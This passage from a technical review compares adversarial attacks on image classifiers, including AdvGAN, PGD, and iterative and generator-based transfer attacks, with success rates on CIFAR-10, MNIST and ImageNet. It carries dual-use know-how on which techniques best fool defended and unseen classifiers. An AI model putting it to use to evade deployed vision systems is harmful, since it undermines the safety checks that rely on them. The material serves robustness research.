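The success rates may also include images that the defended classifiers misclassify without an attack. Wang and Yu's PGD-trained classifier misclassified about a quarter of clean test images, so the differences between attacks are more informative than the rates themselves.

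The optimisation-based attack was a weak baseline for transfer. It searches for a small perturbation, and Xiao and colleagues set its confidence margin to zero, so its objective did not favour moving an image far past the surrogate's decision boundary. A classifier with a slightly different boundary can still label such an image correctly. AdvGAN used the same margin but penalised perturbations only above a chosen size, so its objective favoured small perturbations less strongly.

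In the black-box tests, Xiao and colleagues trained a copy of the target from its outputs and trained AdvGAN's generator against the copy. When they trained the copy only once, the attack succeeded on just 10.3 and 13.3 per cent of images against two CIFAR-10 classifiers, which already got 7.6 and 5.0 per cent wrong without an attack. When they kept querying the target on the generator's latest outputs and updating the copy, success rose to 78.5 and 81.8 per cent. FGSM and the optimisation-based attack made no such queries, so AdvGAN had extra information about the target. These results show that a shared network does not guarantee transfer, which depends heavily on how closely the copy matches the target.

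### The MNIST challenge

AdvGAN's best-known result is first place in a public contest. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST Challenge*, invited attacks on a PGD-trained classifier whose architecture and training code were public but whose weights were secret. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3. AdvGAN left 92.76 per cent of images correctly classified. The runner-up, PGD against three independently trained robust copies of the network, left 93.54 per cent, a difference of 78 images out of 10,000.

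The choice of surrogate mattered more than this difference. PGD against a single robust copy left 97.79 per cent of images correctly classified, and using three copies lowered that by 4.25 points. A perturbation that fools three networks at once is less able to exploit weaknesses specific to one, even though PGD still searches separately for each image.

Xiao and colleagues also report that AdvGAN beat PGD in a semi-white-box attack on the public version of the network, leaving 88.93 per cent of images correctly classified, compared with 93.66 for PGD. This is an exception to the usual shortfall, but the PGD baseline was weak. After Madry and colleagues released the weights of the secret version, a single run of 100-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 92.52 per cent, and 50 random restarts reduced it to 89.62. The best attack on the white-box leaderboard reduced accuracy to 88.00. If the public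 and secret versions are about equally robust, AdvGAN was roughly as strong as PGD with many restarts and about one percentage point weaker than the best attack.

### Iterative attacks designed to transfer

Some iterative attacks transfer well, so optimising each image separately does not inevitably overfit the surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many such attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a budget of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The iterative attacks took ten steps. The table gives the success rates of six attacks in per cent. Its last column averages the rates over three convolutional networks and four vision transformers, excluding the surrogate and the defences.

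| Attack | Surrogate | Seven unseen classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 28.5 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 19.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 34.3 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 50.9 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 86.7 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 96.5 |

I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without a random start, fooled the surrogate on twice as many images as FGSM but transferred less well. This fits the idea that a precise search exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. The other four attacks also search separately for each image and fool the surrogate almost every time, but transfer much better. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient. DIM computes the gradient on randomly resized and padded copies of the image, and MEF looks for perturbations whose neighbours also have a high loss. OPS combines random perturbations with transformations of the input.

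Plain PGD transfers poorly mainly because it follows one classifier's gradient at one exact point. An attacker can correct this without a generator network shared across images, although the stronger iterative attacks take more computation because they typically use several gradients per step. OPS beats I-FGSM by 77 points, while Wang and Yu's generator beat transferred PGD by 7 points in its best pairing with a standard surrogate. Beating plain PGD is therefore weak evidence that a generator can beat the best iterative attack.

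In the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that generator attacks varied widely in effectiveness. Two earlier generators, CDTP and LTP, were the most successful on standard convolutional networks. Two others, including a descendant of AdvGAN, were less effective against vision transformers.

Direct comparisons between generators and iterative attacks give mixed results. *FACL-Attack* (2024) reports that its generator transferred better than iterative attacks with 100 steps, at a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) studied the harder task of making an unseen classifier output a chosen wrong class. Iterative attacks with an added fine-tuning stage performed comparably to two generators, TTP and C-GSP, and better when the target was a DenseNet-121 or VGG-16. Reducing the budget from 16 to 8 hurt the generators more than the iterative attacks. The study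 attributes this to the generators' reliance on semantic patterns, recognisable features of the chosen class that are hard to fit into a small perturbation.

Generators can also lose their speed advantage in this task. TTP needs a separate generator for every chosen class and surrogate. Covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes with four surrogates would take 4,000 generators, so *Everywhere Attack* (2025) compares TTP with iterative attacks on only ten classes.

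### Better transfer without a larger generator

Recent generator studies have mostly changed the training objective. In *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined generators with six residual blocks and found that the early blocks preserve object outlines better than the later ones. They added a training term that keeps the early features close to those of a "teacher", a copy of the generator that uses a running average of its weights. The added term does not make the finished generator larger or slower.

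They added this term to six existing generator attacks and tested each on the ImageNet validation set with 21 classifiers of several types. The classifiers' accuracy averaged 73.77 per cent without an attack. The term helped most with CDA, which trains on the surrogate's output scores, lowering accuracy under attack by a further 6.89 points. It helped least with PDCL, the attack of Yang and colleagues, lowering accuracy by only a further 0.07 points.

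For a third attack, BIA, the term lowered accuracy from 45.17 to 44.13 per cent. Accuracy was 45.76 per cent when the term was applied to the middle blocks instead and 45.79 per cent when it was applied to the late blocks, so both made the attack slightly weaker than leaving the term out.

Adversarially trained classifiers were again hard to fool. BIA with the new term lowered the accuracy of three of them by 3.5 to 8.4 points. Jeong and colleagues compared their method only with other generators, so their results do not show how it compares with attacks such as MEF and OPS.

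*NAT* (2025) trained 512 generators, each targeting a different neuron in the same layer of a VGG-16. Some transferred much better than others, so *NAT* kept those that worked best on a held-out DenseNet-121. The differences came from the choice of neuron, which again suggests that the training objective matters a great deal. Testing on a held-out classifier also gives the attacker information that a single surrogate cannot provide.

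In *AIM*, Li, Ma and Jiang (2025) argue that the generator's capability does limit transfer, because the generator lacks information about "what or where to transfer". They added a small module that feeds a second image into the generator's intermediate layers. In attacks towards a chosen class, this guiding image is an example of that class. They report better transfer than earlier methods for these attacks, but only comparable results when any wrong class will do. The module adds parameters in both cases, so the information in the guiding image is a more likely reason for the gain than the extra capacity. However, the gain could also reflect their changes to the training losses, or the greater room for improvement in attacks towards a chosen class.

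### Generator width on unseen classifiers

Few controlled tests measure how generator size affects attacks on unseen image classifiers, and the clearest is Wang and Yu's comparison of two widths. When the surrogate and target were both standard classifiers, the target correctly classified 14.74 per cent of images attacked by the wide generator and 41.40 per cent of those attacked by the narrow one. The extra width lowered accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the unseen target, slightly more than the 25.0 points on the surrogate.

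The wide generator transferred better than the narrow one, which is the opposite of what the one-pixel example predicts. On the unseen classifier, the wide generator kept 89 per cent of the accuracy drop it had caused on the classifier it was trained on, and the narrow one kept 81 per cent. The noise generator, which cannot adapt to individual images, kept 69 per cent, less than PGD's 76. If a generator's limits were the main reason for its transfer, the noise generator should have kept the most and the wide generator the least.

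The label generator fits the explanation better. Its ten fixed patterns left the unseen classifier with 23.29 per cent accuracy, almost the same as transferred PGD, although PGD had lowered the surrogate's accuracy by ten points more. Patterns shared by all the images of a class can evidently transfer well. But PGD sometimes loses little in transfer too. Between two standard classifiers with ten times as many filters, it left the second with 9.14 per cent accuracy and kept 91 per cent of the accuracy drop it had caused on the surrogate.

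The wide generator transferred better than the narrow one in seven of the nine pairings of surrogate and target. In the other two, where a generator trained on the standard classifier attacked a defended one, the narrow generator did better by 1.0 and 2.1 points. This could mean that the wide generator had specialised in weaknesses that only undefended classifiers have, but both differences are small, and each generator seems to have been trained only once.

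More capacity can also improve the attack on the surrogates while making transfer worse, as it did in the vision-language experiments of Shahgir and colleagues. Wang and Yu's unseen standard classifier was much closer to its surrogate, differing only in random seed. Even when studies change the architecture, the target and surrogate usually have a lot in common. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) notes that most evaluations assume knowledge of the target's training data and its list of labels. A wide generator's advantage might shrink on a target that shares neither with the surrogate.
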